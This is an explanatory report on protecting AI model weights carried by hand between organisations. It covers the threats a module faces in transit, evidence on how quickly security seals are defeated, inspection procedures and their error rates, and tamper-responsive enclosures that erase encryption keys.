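# Tamper-Evident Seals, Audit Trails and Status Monitoring for Physically Transported AI Model Modules

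## What is an AI model module, and why is one carried by hand?

An AI model module is a piece of hardware used to transport an AI model, with or without the processors to run it. Most of what it holds is weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The sender loads and seals the module, the carrier moves it, and the recipient receives and checks it. Seals, audit trails (records of who did what to the module, and when) and status monitoring help the sender and recipient find out what happened to it in transit. Nobody appears to have published a test of a complete transport system for AI modules. Most of the evidence comes from security seals, cryptographic hardware, the appliances companies use to ship data in bulk, and research on verifying AI hardware, and applying it to AI modules takes some care.

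In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico with armed security and locked metal briefcases. Keating (2026) reported in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that the briefcases held the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, for installation on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that Venado was running o3, but did not mention how the model got there. Keating does not describe any seals or say what the laboratory checked before loading the files, or whether OpenAI had encrypted them.

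In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives. Huang and Lin (2025) report in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, in the Wall Street Journal, that the drives held 80 terabytes of training data and that the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. The servers contained advanced Nvidia chips of a kind that the United States restricts from sale to China. The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters (another word for weights). Huang and Lin don't name the company or say how the engineers carried the results, though it was probably on drives. Fortune (2025) noted that Malaysia's government was verifying the reports a week later.

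The engineers had split their drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, whereas OpenAI's courier came with guards. More importantly, one company was sender, carrier and recipient in the Malaysian case, so it didn't have to trust another party or prove anything to one. At Los Alamos, a private developer handed its product to a government laboratory, and each side had reasons to want evidence of what had happened to the briefcases.

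### Drive, cartridge or sealed computer

The simplest module is a passive drive, which does little more than store the weights. The sender encrypts them so that only someone with a secret key can read them. The recipient plugs the drive into its own servers, enters the key and copies all the weights onto them. The sender must then trust the recipient about how many copies exist.

*CHAMP* (Brogan, Yohe and Cornett, 2025) describes a design from Oak Ridge National Laboratory for plug-in cartridges with their own processors. It is meant for field operators who want to switch between tasks such as face recognition and object tracking by swapping hardware. Each cartridge is about the size of a thick USB stick, draws 5 to 10 watts or less, and contains a low-power accelerator (a chip for running neural networks), some memory and a controller for the connection to the host computer. When an operator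 pushes one in, the ground pin makes contact first, then power, then data. The host pauses for between a few milliseconds and a second and starts a handshake, in which the cartridge sends its data format and a "capability ID". The host then adds the new function at the right position in its processing chain.

That ID is enough for quick swapping by non-technical staff, which is what CHAMP was designed for, but it establishes little about a cartridge that has been transported. It is a predefined code for a type of function, so two face-recognition cartridges report the same code, and a counterfeit could report it too. The operator cannot tell from the handshake which individual cartridge has arrived, or whether it still contains what its maker installed. The initial design also relies on FPGAs, chips whose circuits an owner can reprogram for a different job. This is useful in the field, but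 it makes it harder to know that nobody has reprogrammed them.

Their prototype also falls some way short of the design. In place of the cartridges, Brogan and colleagues used up to five off-the-shelf USB accelerators on a shared 5 Gbit/s connection, all running MobileNetV2, a small vision model. One Intel stick handled 15 frames per second. With five sticks, each working on every frame, the rate fell to 6, mostly because of congestion on the shared connection and coordination work on the host. Hardware of this size is far too small to hold a frontier model. The division of labour matters for larger modules because the weights can stay inside while images go in and labels come out.

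A sealed computer takes that division furthest. Its storage, processors and keys are in one closed enclosure, and the module runs the model itself, so the recipient sends in questions and gets back answers without ever handling the weights. It can also produce attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it has started. ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage* covers a similar device from 2026 that runs AI models for the US military with no network connection, at classification levels up to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, though the article does not describe it as sealed.

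In a hypothetical shipment, a developer loads 1 TB (10¹² bytes) of encrypted weights into a sealed computer, and a carrier takes 72 hours to bring it to a site with no outside network connection. The size is realistic. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, puts the storage for frontier models' weights in the terabytes.

### Why not send it over a network?

Modules are seldom carried by hand for speed. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, which a 10 Gbit/s link transfers in a little over 13 minutes, or somewhat longer in practice because of overhead. The transfer takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes at 1 Gbit/s and about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s. Carrying the terabyte on the 72-hour trip averages roughly 31 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home connections.

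In the Malaysian case, however, Huang and Lin write that the engineers flew because sending the training data over the internet could take months. At a steady 100 Mbit/s, the 80 terabytes they carried out would need 74 days. If the results they brought back amounted to 500 gigabytes, sending those would have taken about 11 hours. Training data can therefore be too big to send over a connection that is fast enough for the finished model. The reporters give no reason for carrying the parameters home by hand; perhaps it was merely convenient, as the engineers were flying anyway.

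Isolation is a much better reason. An air-gapped network has no connection to any unsecured network, so someone has to carry in anything that goes onto it. Vox describes the Los Alamos computers as a closed system, cut off from the wider internet, and Los Alamos National Laboratory had announced that Venado would move to a classified network shared with researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. But OpenAI may have chosen briefcases and guards for a machine that was not yet on that network, so it is unclear how much isolation explains here. Keating dates the move to August 2025, about three months after the briefcases arrived, while the laboratory said on 28 August only that it had happened "earlier this year".

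Demand for isolated AI is growing. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reported on an arrangement under which US agencies run Nvidia's Nemotron models on their own isolated systems, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

Custody is another reason to carry a module by hand. A module is in one place at a time, somebody signs for it, and the sender can count how many have left the building. RAND's experts considered it critical to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and a numbered box with a signature sheet fits that practice better than a file transfer does. Los Alamos already kept nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network on magnetic tapes. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, showed Keating a shelf of these tapes, served by a robot.

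However, carrying a model by hand removes the protection that its size provides. RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to notice or prevent, and for stronger protection it recommended hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. A module holds the whole model in portable form, so whoever takes the box has all 10¹² bytes at once.

### What can go wrong on the way

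Copying is the threat senders think of first. An attacker needs at least 27 minutes to read out 1 TB through a 5 Gbit/s port like the one in the CHAMP prototype, which is under one per cent of a 72-hour trip. The module then continues its trip with nothing missing. If the sender encrypted the weights properly, the copy is useless without the key, but the thief can keep it and wait for the key to leak. This is one reason to send the key separately and release it late.

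An attacker might instead alter the weights or the software that runs them. This mainly harms the recipient, which would then rely on a model that differs from the one it ordered, perhaps in ways it would not notice in ordinary use.

In a substitution, the recipient gets a look-alike and the genuine module goes somewhere else. The look-alike could contain a different model or a copy of the encrypted files. If it contains a copy, every check on the files succeeds, and the look-alike can capture the key once somebody supplies it.

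The hardest threat to find may be an extra component or changed chip hidden inside a module that otherwise works as it should. A historical case became public in May 2014, when the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal US National Security Agency document, leaked by Edward Snowden, in his book *No Place to Hide*. In the 2010 document, an agency manager explained that staff intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to targets abroad, took them to a secret location, installed implants that would report back over the network, then repackaged the goods and sent them on. One such implant first reported back after several months. Photographs showed employees opening a box from the network company Cisco.

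Those were routers, and no comparable report about an AI module has come out. But a sealed computer is also shipped electronics, and it goes to the kind of site an intelligence agency would want to reach. An added device is more dangerous to the recipient than a bad model, because the recipient's own staff carry it past the air gap. Some hostile devices don't require an intelligence agency's workshop. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives its user full remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

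How much each threat matters depends on the model. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model whose weights are already public, so copying is not a concern for a module carrying an unmodified open model. The other three threats still apply, and the recipient has as much reason to inspect the module as if it carried o3.

### How capable an attacker?

A lock that stops a curious warehouse worker may not delay an intelligence service by an hour, so any claim about protection needs to specify the attacker. The most useful scale for AI weights comes from RAND's 2024 study, which sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It defines each of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

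| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
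| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The best-resourced states at full effort |

A dishonest driver or packing clerk belongs at OC3, while an agency that diverts parcels and rebuilds their contents belongs at OC4 or OC5.

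The scale fits transport imperfectly. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights and excluded model integrity, so it covers only copying among the four threats above. Applying its attacker classes to alteration, substitution and hidden additions is reasonable, but goes beyond the study's scope. Its five settings range from training to on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model, and do not include transport by van or aircraft. Under "security during transport and use", the SL2 benchmark calls for encryption in transit, and SL4 adds confidential computing (processors that keep data encrypted or isolated even while working on it). SL2 also calls for weights to be kept on servers and off local devices. A storage drive carried in a briefcase fits that rule poorly, though a sealed computer could perhaps count as a small mobile server.

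RAND reports another weakness in its study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and rated 38 attack methods in nine categories. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply-chain attacks and the recruitment of insiders, which are the attacks that matter most to a module in transit. Their answers also diverged more over OC4 and OC5 than over the lower classes. A claim that a box "meets SL4" would therefore rest on the part of the scale where the experts disagreed most.

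RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, sets out 262 specific controls for the middle level of the scale, adapted from the US government's standard security catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53. The controls address 31 attacks that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders, and an organisation should be able to introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. In another report, RAND extended the five levels from weights to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, and listed 44 ways to steal it. The SL3 report is more useful for planning a shipment because it gives a developer a list to work through before the module leaves, and it covers the attackers a commercial carrier is most likely to meet.

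### The basic tools

Four cryptographic tools recur in everything that follows, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

Encryption prevents someone who copies the data from reading it without the key, but does not by itself protect against alteration. With some methods, an attacker who cannot read the encrypted data can still change it, and the recipient gets no warning when decrypting the altered version.

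A hash detects the change. It is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from data of any length, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. The common function SHA-256 gives a 32-byte hash for the terabyte in the invented shipment. There are far more possible files than hashes, so many files must share each hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches a given one. The recipient recalculates the hash on arrival and compares it with the sender's. The comparison is worthless if the sender's hash travelled unprotected in the same box, because whoever changed the weights could have replaced the hash to match.

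A digital signature closes that gap. The sender has a private key and a public key. For a file *m* with hash *H(m)*, the sender uses the private key to compute a signature *s*. The recipient recomputes *H(m)* and uses the public key to check whether *s* matches it. Only the holder of the private key could have made *s*, but anyone can check it. The recipient needs to have the right public key beforehand, by some route other than the module.

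A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job with a single secret key that both sides share. The sender computes a tag from the message and the key, and the recipient repeats the calculation and compares the results. MACs are fast, which suits short, frequent messages such as a module's reports that all is well. But either side could have produced the tag, so a MAC, unlike a signature, cannot prove to a third party what the module reported if the two sides later disagree.

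None of these tools says anything about the box. Perfectly encrypted, correctly signed weights can arrive in a counterfeit computer, or in the genuine one with a transmitter inside. For the hardware, engineers use three terms that are easy to confuse:

- **Tamper-resistant** hardware is hard to open or alter, for instance because it has a hardened steel case.
- **Tamper-evident** hardware shows signs after somebody has opened or altered it, and an inspector can find them. A numbered seal that breaks when the lid lifts is the usual example.
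- **Tamper-responsive** hardware detects an intrusion and acts at once, usually by erasing its keys.

The sealed computer in the invented shipment could have all three properties, and each would fail in a different way. The steel case only delays an attacker, who has 72 hours. The sensors that protect the keys need power for the whole trip. The seal needs no power, but it depends on a person at the isolated site who inspects it closely and knows what it looked like when it left.

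## What does an intact seal prove?

A passive seal, which needs no power, records that somebody opened the module but does almost nothing to stop them. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, contrasted seals with locks, which delay an intruder, and with burglar alarms, which alert others while the intruder is still there. Roger Johnston is a physicist who ran a team at Los Alamos, and later worked at Argonne National Laboratory, looking for ways to defeat security devices. He dislikes the word "tamper-proof" and pointed out in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005) that a seal nobody could tamper with would never show evidence of tampering.

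Johnston and Warner, in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, give two minimum requirements for any seal. It must have something unique about it, such as a serial number, because otherwise an intruder could replace it with a new seal of the same type. Somebody must also inspect it to check for tampering.

Suppose the sealed computer in the invented shipment arrives with an unbroken seal on its lid. Perhaps nobody opened it, but somebody may have opened the lid and then reattached the seal or attached a convincing copy, or gone in through an unsealed side of the case. The recipient's confidence should depend mostly on how hard it is to do these things unnoticed.

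### Seals that a module might carry

Numbered mechanical seals are the most familiar kind. A plastic strap, wire loop, steel cable or bolt passes through matching holes in the lid and case, then closes. Its maker intends the closure to be irreversible, and cutting the seal off should be the easiest way to remove it. Some, called barrier seals, are also locks and can withstand hundreds or thousands of pounds of force. Johnston regards them as a compromise, neither the best lock nor the best seal.

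Adhesive labels placed across a seam tear or leave a printed warning behind when someone peels them off. They suit computers because the case needs no special hole. Their grip depends heavily on the surface, though, so a label that sticks well to cardboard may lift cleanly from painted steel.

A sealed bag is attractive for a drive because it encloses the whole module, including the ports and every side of the case. But in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) list packaging that they had opened and closed again without leaving obvious signs. The list includes adhesive labels and tamper-evident bags, including the kind police use for evidence.

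Other seals rely on a random pattern, which is harder to copy than a number. In one type, a bundle of optical fibres loops through the lid. The sender photographs the end of the bundle before dispatch, and the recipient photographs it on arrival. If someone has cut or replaced the bundle, the two pictures differ. Johnston and Warner also describe a "beads-in-a-box" seal, whose pattern is the arrangement of loose beads. The inspector switches rapidly between the old and new images, and any bead that has moved seems to jump. The same comparison could work for any random texture on a module's case, provided the first photograph reaches the recipient by a separate route.

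### How long seals lasted under attack

Johnston's team bought or borrowed seals in everyday use, worked out how to beat them, and timed the attacks. The first large study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1997), covered 94 designs, including 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables, 13 plastic seals, three electronic seals and two passive fibre-optic ones. The team defeated all 94. By 2006 it had closely studied and defeated 244 designs, half of them in use for critical applications and 46 for nuclear safeguards (checks that nuclear material has not gone missing).

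| | 94 designs | 244 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks demonstrated | 132 | 393 |
| Mean time to defeat | 4.3 minutes, over all attacks | 1.4 minutes, for the fastest attack on each seal |
| Spread of times | 3 seconds to 125 minutes | Median 43 seconds; every seal within about 30 minutes |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $78 (median $5) |
| Correlation between price and defeat time | 0.08 | 0.10 |

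The first mean time, 4.3 minutes, averages every attack, while the second, 1.4 minutes, counts only the quickest attack on each seal. The drop therefore doesn't show that seals got worse.

In the larger study, price had almost no relation to how long a seal resisted defeat. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, yet each extra dollar went with only 0.3 seconds more resistance on average. The correlation between price and defeat time was 0.10, so a straight-line fit explains only about 1% of the variation in defeat times. Johnston found that electronic seals, as people used them at the time, were not much better than cheap mechanical ones. Electronic seals have more parts to attack, and inspectors tended to believe the electronic reader even when the seal was visibly damaged.

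These times are very short compared with a 72-hour trip. The median attack would take about one six-thousandth of the trip. Even the slowest attack in the first study, at a little over two hours, would fit between two stops. All the attacks in that study used tools that one person could carry.

### What counted as a defeat

Johnston's team counted a seal as defeated only when somebody removed it, then put it or a counterfeit back, and the usual inspection would miss the change. Removing the seal alone didn't count, since an inspector would see that it was missing. For the usual inspection, the team took the procedure that inspectors actually followed for the seal's application, if there was one. Otherwise it used the manufacturer's recommended procedure or one it judged typical.

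The team's evidence that an inspection would miss the change is less satisfactory. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that rigorous blind or double-blind tests with real users confirmed 7% of the 393 attacks, and less formal tests confirmed another 7%. For 22%, users watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work, and for 30% a briefing convinced them. The team had no user available for the remaining 34% and relied on its own experience. Tests in which inspectors examined attacked seals therefore confirmed only about one attack in seven. The evidence for the rest is expert judgement, which may well be right but does not measure how often an inspector would be fooled.

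A defeat is also a matter of degree. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, sorted defeats into four types by the depth of inspection that each would survive:

1. the normal inspection for that seal;
2. an unusually careful look at the outside;
3. opening the seal and examining the inside as well;
4. the best available forensic analysis.

They put about 15% of the 289 defeats they had demonstrated by then in the fourth type, because they could not name any technique that would reveal those defeats. So for most of the attacks, an inspector who looked harder than usual would have had some chance of detecting the tampering. A recipient expecting one valuable module can inspect it much more closely than a customs officer with a queue of lorries can inspect each seal.

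The published times are also for a well-practised attacker and leave out the time spent becoming proficient. Half of the successful attacks took 12 minutes or less to think up, but becoming proficient often took much longer. A driver who decides on impulse to look inside won't manage it in 43 seconds, but someone who has known about the shipment for a month might, since manufacturers often give away free samples to practise on. The results are also at least twenty years old, and individual products have surely changed since then. On the other hand, the team often had little money and few samples, and it rarely needed more than simple tools. An intelligence agency would have fewer constraints.

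Inspectors vary as much as seals do. At a 2006 conference on seals, the team had about 70 tamper-detection experts try to pick out which food and drug packages a student had tampered with, and they did no better than chance. Consumer packages are weaker than cargo seals, but the experts knew they were looking for tampering. In another experiment, volunteers tried to distinguish genuine impressions in clay from forgeries made with materials available in the ancient world. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they called too many genuine impressions fake. The forgeries were 7.5% to 9.5% too small, which an inspector might not notice without a genuine impression for comparison.

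Johnston and Garcia warn that such experiments can mislead in either direction. Managers tend to send their best inspectors, who are alert and may not follow their everyday routine. Alert inspectors catch more tampering but also raise more false alarms, so a test that counts only successful detections will make the procedure look better than it is.

### New Jersey's voting machines

A lawsuit in New Jersey produced an unusually detailed record of how an organisation used seals in practice. The plaintiffs wanted the courts to reject the state's electronic voting machines, and Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, was their expert witness. He therefore had a reason to find fault, but he demonstrated some of the faults in front of the judge. The state relied on seals to prevent anyone from replacing the chips that held the vote-counting software. Without seals, replacing the chips took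 less than seven minutes.

*Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) reports that until 2008 the cover over the voting machines' chips had a hole for a seal, but the hole was empty on the machines Appel examined. A plastic strap secured only the removable cartridge that stored the votes. After the polls closed, workers were supposed to cut the strap and write its serial number on a form. Appel looked at 50 forms from the February 2008 primary, and only half had a seal number. That November, his observers watched workers close five polling stations, and at two of them the workers left the seals on the floor.

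The workers had received two hours of training in how to run an election. The manuals Appel read, from three counties, gave no instructions for inspecting seals. No one gave the workers the list of seal numbers that should have been on the machines, so they could not have recognised a substitute seal even if they had looked. No county clerk refused to certify an election because of a missing number.

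The state responded by adding three kinds of seal for the November 2008 election. Appel, an amateur at defeating seals, found ways past them. The state then chose a new set. In court, he removed and replaced every seal in that set in under 45 minutes, which allowed time to change the chips as well. Judge Linda Feinberg wrote that "to the court's untrained eye, most of the seals appeared unaltered".

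The next proposal had six kinds of seal in nine places. One kind was a tape so soft that the state's director of elections spoiled nine seals in a row before he got one to stick properly. Johnston testified that he had never seen so many seals on one system, and that even nuclear safeguards used three at most. He thought the extra seals reduced security, because inspectors could not look at any one of them for long and needed training for every type.

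In February 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a procedure for using its seals, with a training curriculum and rules for recording serial numbers. *Seals on NJ voting machines, as of 2011* (2011), a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that the state missed the July deadline and that the court rejected its first two attempts. By March 2011 the court had not decided whether the state had complied.

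The New Jersey seals were poor, so the case doesn't prove that procedure was the only problem. But better seals would not have made the arrangement secure before 2008. If half the forms have no number and nobody compares the rest with a list, an intruder doesn't need to defeat the seal and can just replace it with any seal of the right colour.

Appel also thought the judge was too hopeful that a good procedure could secure these machines. He argued that seals can work on a container designed for them, for a limited time, against attackers with limited access, and in an organisation that rewards people for reporting anomalies. The voting machines met none of these conditions, since they spent years in warehouses and school gyms. The invented shipment does better on some of them, because its maker can design the case for seals and 72 hours is a short time to guard it. But a dishonest driver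 may be alone with the computer for most of those hours, and staff at the receiving site who have waited weeks for the model may be reluctant to report a scratch on a label.

Some researchers bypassed the seals on the voting machines that Appel attacked. One group altered the panel of buttons on the front, and another used a cartridge port that no set of seals had covered. Similarly, an intact seal on a module's lid is no evidence about its ports or about anything that happened before the sender closed the lid. Princeton CITP observed that perfect seals on the voting machines could lock fraudulent software inside.

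### What a good procedure contains

Johnston is more hopeful about his results than many of the security managers who hear them. He argues that a modest seal used very carefully can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. About 60% of the attacks his team devised had simple, cheap countermeasures, and roughly another 30% had feasible but harder ones. Most of these countermeasures left the seal unchanged and altered how people fit and inspect it.

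His name for these practices is the "use protocol", and it starts when somebody orders the seals. For a module, the lists that Johnston and Appel give would come to something like this:

- **Buying and storing.** The sender chooses a seal that suits the material of the case, makes sure that the manufacturer won't sell the same serial numbers to anyone else, and keeps the spares locked up.
- **Fitting.** A trained person fits the seals wherever someone would have to open the case, and checks first that it is properly closed.
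- **Recording.** The sender notes which number is on which module, photographs each seal in close-up, and protects these records from alteration. They reach the recipient separately from the module.
- **Training.** Inspectors handle genuine seals and attacked ones of the same type, and learn which marks are normal wear.
- **Inspecting.** The recipient compares the seal with the photographs and with a genuine sample, then examines the rest of the case. Some seals only reveal tampering when the inspector takes them off, because a label that somebody has lifted and replaced peels differently.
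- **Responding.** Both sides agree beforehand what will happen if something looks wrong, and who decides.
- **Disposing.** The recipient destroys used seals, since their parts are useful to a counterfeiter.

Cost was a serious objection in New Jersey. Princeton CITP's *What an expert on seals has to say* estimated that the inspections would cost more than $100,000 per election for the state's 10,000 machines. That is about $10 per machine, and a developer sending out a model that cost millions to train could easily afford a hundred times as much for one module.

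Few people have tested Johnston's argument, and this is its weak point. By his own account, sponsors of such studies will rarely pay for rigorous tests of the countermeasures. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) adds that seal users almost never adopt the simple changes that would help. It seems very likely that trained inspectors with good photographs would catch more tampering than New Jersey's poll workers did, but how much more is unknown, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI modules.

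It also matters whom the inspector works for. In elections, the officials who inspect the seals may be the people the public needs to check. A reader of Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* suggested that several rival parties should each fit and inspect their own seal. A sender and recipient who distrust each other could do much the same if the recipient sent someone to the packing room. This would add a second seal to learn about, but each side would only have to know its own.

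### How much should an inspection change anyone's mind?

Even a good inspection makes two kinds of error. It passes some modules that somebody has tampered with, and it flags some clean ones. To see what a result means, one also needs to know how common tampering is, and Bayes' theorem combines the three figures. The figures here are invented. Suppose that attackers tamper with 1 module in 1,000, and that the inspection catches 60% of tampering and wrongly flags 2% of clean modules. For a flagged module,

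P(tampering | flag) = (0.60 × 0.001) / (0.60 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.029

If attackers have tampered with 100 out of 100,000 modules, the inspection flags 60 of them, along with 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Of the 2,058 flagged modules, 60 have been tampered with, or about 2.9%. Of the 97,942 that pass, 40 have been tampered with, or about 0.04%.

A flag therefore raises the probability of tampering about 29-fold, but the module is still almost certainly clean. A recipient who accuses the carrier because of a flag alone will nearly always be wrong. A pass lowers the probability by about 60%, from 0.1% to 0.04%. Most of the recipient's confidence in a module that passes comes from the assumption that tampering is rare, rather than from the seal.

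That assumption may not suit a valuable module. If the sender believes that a capable group has a 1 in 10 chance of tampering with this shipment, the same inspection leaves a 4.3% chance of tampering after a pass and 77% after a flag. The 60% detection rate also depends on the attacker. It might be near 100% for a clumsy thief and close to zero for someone who has practised on fifty samples. The experts at the 2006 conference are an extreme case, because they did no better than chance. If inspectors flag clean and tampered items equally often, neither a pass nor a flag changes the probability of tampering.

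Raising the detection rate and cutting false alarms improve different results. If training raised the detection rate from 60% to 90%, the risk after a pass would fall to about 0.01%, but a flagged module would still have only a 4.3% chance of being bad. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2%, with detection still at 60%, would raise that chance to 23%. Clear photographs and seals that go on cleanly help reduce false alarms. The tape that New Jersey's director of elections spoiled nine times would have produced them constantly.

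A second check would also help if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, a module that failed both would have a 47% chance of being bad. Two people looking at the same scratched label would not make independent errors, so the second check should use a different method.

An attacker may also want to cause a false alarm. Appel noted that anyone could cast doubt on an election just by cutting the seals on voting machines. Someone who wants to delay a model's arrival could likewise cut a module's seals in seconds, without knowing how to defeat them.

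### Seals that leave nothing to copy

Johnston thinks ordinary seals have a design flaw that no inspector can fully make up for. They have to preserve evidence of an opening until the inspection, perhaps for days, while the intruder is free to repair the damage or fit a new seal. His alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, holds a secret from the moment the sender fits it, and the secret's presence indicates that nobody has opened the module. Opening the module erases the secret. The intruder has no damage to hide, and can't make a convincing replacement without knowing the secret.

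The team's best-known prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and cost about $8 in parts. Unlike the seals described so far, it needs a battery. It works as follows:

1. When the sender presses the start button, the seal picks a random secret key, which the sender also keeps.
2. Every minute, it combines the key with the time to compute a new two-letter code. The display stays blank.
3. When a sensor detects light, because somebody has opened the container, the seal erases the key within microseconds, along with part of the program that computes the codes.
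4. The display then permanently shows the time of opening and the code for that minute.

If the recipient opens the container at 14:10 on the third day, the display should show that time and the matching code. If an intruder had opened it on the second day, the display would show that day's time and the seal would no longer hold the key. The intruder could program a fake display to show 14:10, but would have only one attempt to guess the two-letter code. Each letter is one of 13, so the chance of success is 1 in 169, or about 0.6%. A longer code would cost very little. Johnston calculates that four bytes of secret data would reduce the chance to 1 in 4.3 billion.

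The inspector doesn't need to know the code in advance and can read it to the sender over an ordinary telephone line. This solves the common problem of inspectors reporting checks they never made, because nobody can report the right code without opening the container and looking at the display.

The odds of guessing the code don't apply to an intruder who gets in without triggering the sensor, because the key is left untouched. A light sensor is of limited use if the intruder works in the dark or the container lets light in. Johnston's team could add up to 14 more sensors, such as ones for movement or magnetic fields, but each creates new ways to raise a false alarm. A flat battery looks the same as an attack, so the seal erases its key when the voltage drops. Anyone who holds the sender's copy of the key can forge the right code, which makes a dishonest employee at the sender more dangerous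 than one at the carrier.

Johnston and Warner acknowledge most of these difficulties. They list battery life, the control of keys, the choice of sensors and the rate of false alarms as open problems, and admit that their prototypes may not be the best way to carry out the idea. They also complain that nobody is interested in better seals. A better seal should be easier to add to a computer than to most cargo, since the computer already contains a processor, a clock and secret keys that its owner would rather lose than have stolen.

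## How can a module detect that it is being opened and erase its secrets?

A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the secrets an intruder wants while the intruder is still at work, whereas an anti-evidence seal erases a code so that an inspector will notice the opening later. Banks rely on such enclosures in hardware security modules (HSMs), which store cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them. Götte and Scheuermann point out in *Can’t Touch This* (2022) that an HSM, unlike a seal, checks itself continuously and so has to contain the equipment for doing so.

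A strong case without sensors delays an attacker only briefly. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture in which David Boak of the US National Security Agency said that even the best safes withstand an expert using brute force for only several minutes. Steel has not become much harder since then.

### From a cut track to an erased key

The usual sensor is a mesh, a foil with fine conductive tracks that wraps around the electronics. Makers often set it in hard resin so that nobody can peel it off in one piece. In the sealed computer, it would work like this:

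1. The sender closes the enclosure. A small monitoring circuit inside, running on its own battery, measures the mesh and stores the readings as a reference.
2. During the trip, the circuit repeats the measurement several times a second. In IBM's 4758, a cryptographic coprocessor from around the turn of the century, it checks for broken tracks, short circuits and changes in conductivity.
3. The circuit compares each reading with the reference. A difference above a set threshold counts as tampering.
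4. The circuit then erases the secret key, which engineers call zeroization. The key is in a small memory that loses its contents without power, so a dead battery erases it too.

The main processor plays no part in the erasure. *Chaotic Memory Randomization for Securing Embedded Systems* (2016) notes that the 4758 clears its memory without using software, so a crashed or hacked program cannot prevent it.

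The hard part is setting the alarm threshold. If an attacker disables a 5 mm by 5 mm patch of a 100 mm by 100 mm mesh, the resistance changes by about 0.25%. Detecting this change requires a circuit with at least 9 bits of precision, according to Götte and Scheuermann, and a mesh whose resistance doesn't drift by as much on its own. But the resistance of copper rises by roughly 0.4% per degree Celsius, so warming the module by less than one degree has the same effect as the attack. Designers can compensate by comparing neighbouring tracks, which warm up together, but some drift always remains.

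A low threshold also produces false alarms. A circuit that checks four times a second makes about 1.04 million checks in 72 hours. If each check had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the module would have a 65% chance of erasing its key by mistake. Reducing that to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a hundred million per check. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors come in clusters, for instance on one very cold night. The circuit could wait for several bad readings in a row before erasing the key, but that would give an intruder more time.

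*High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) describes a design that tries to get more information from each measurement by sending a sharp electrical pulse into the mesh and timing the echoes. The pattern of echoes is a fingerprint of the mesh, and damage adds a new echo (Hackaday, *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry*, 2026). A pulse travels about 15 cm per nanosecond along a circuit board, so the echo from a cut 30 cm down the track would return after about 4 nanoseconds. A resistance reading combines the whole track into one number, so a small, local change is easy to miss.

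### Why erase the key and leave the weights?

The sealed computer holds 10¹² bytes of weights. At 5 GB/s, overwriting them would take 200 seconds, and an intruder could stop it by cutting the power. Solid-state drives also keep spare blocks that ordinary overwriting may miss.

If the sender has encrypted the weights with a 256-bit key, the circuit only has to erase 32 bytes. At the same 5 GB/s that would take 6.4 nanoseconds, though in practice the sensors and switches take longer than the erasure. The encrypted terabyte stays on the drive, and an attacker would have about 10⁷⁷ possible keys to try.

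Zeroization erases only the copy of the key inside the module. If the sender keeps another copy, a false alarm causes a delay but not the loss of the model. However, a thief can try to steal that copy instead. The protection is much weaker once the computer is running, because the processors hold decrypted weights in their working memory. The enclosure has to cover that memory too, and the module has to erase it along with the key when an alarm goes off.

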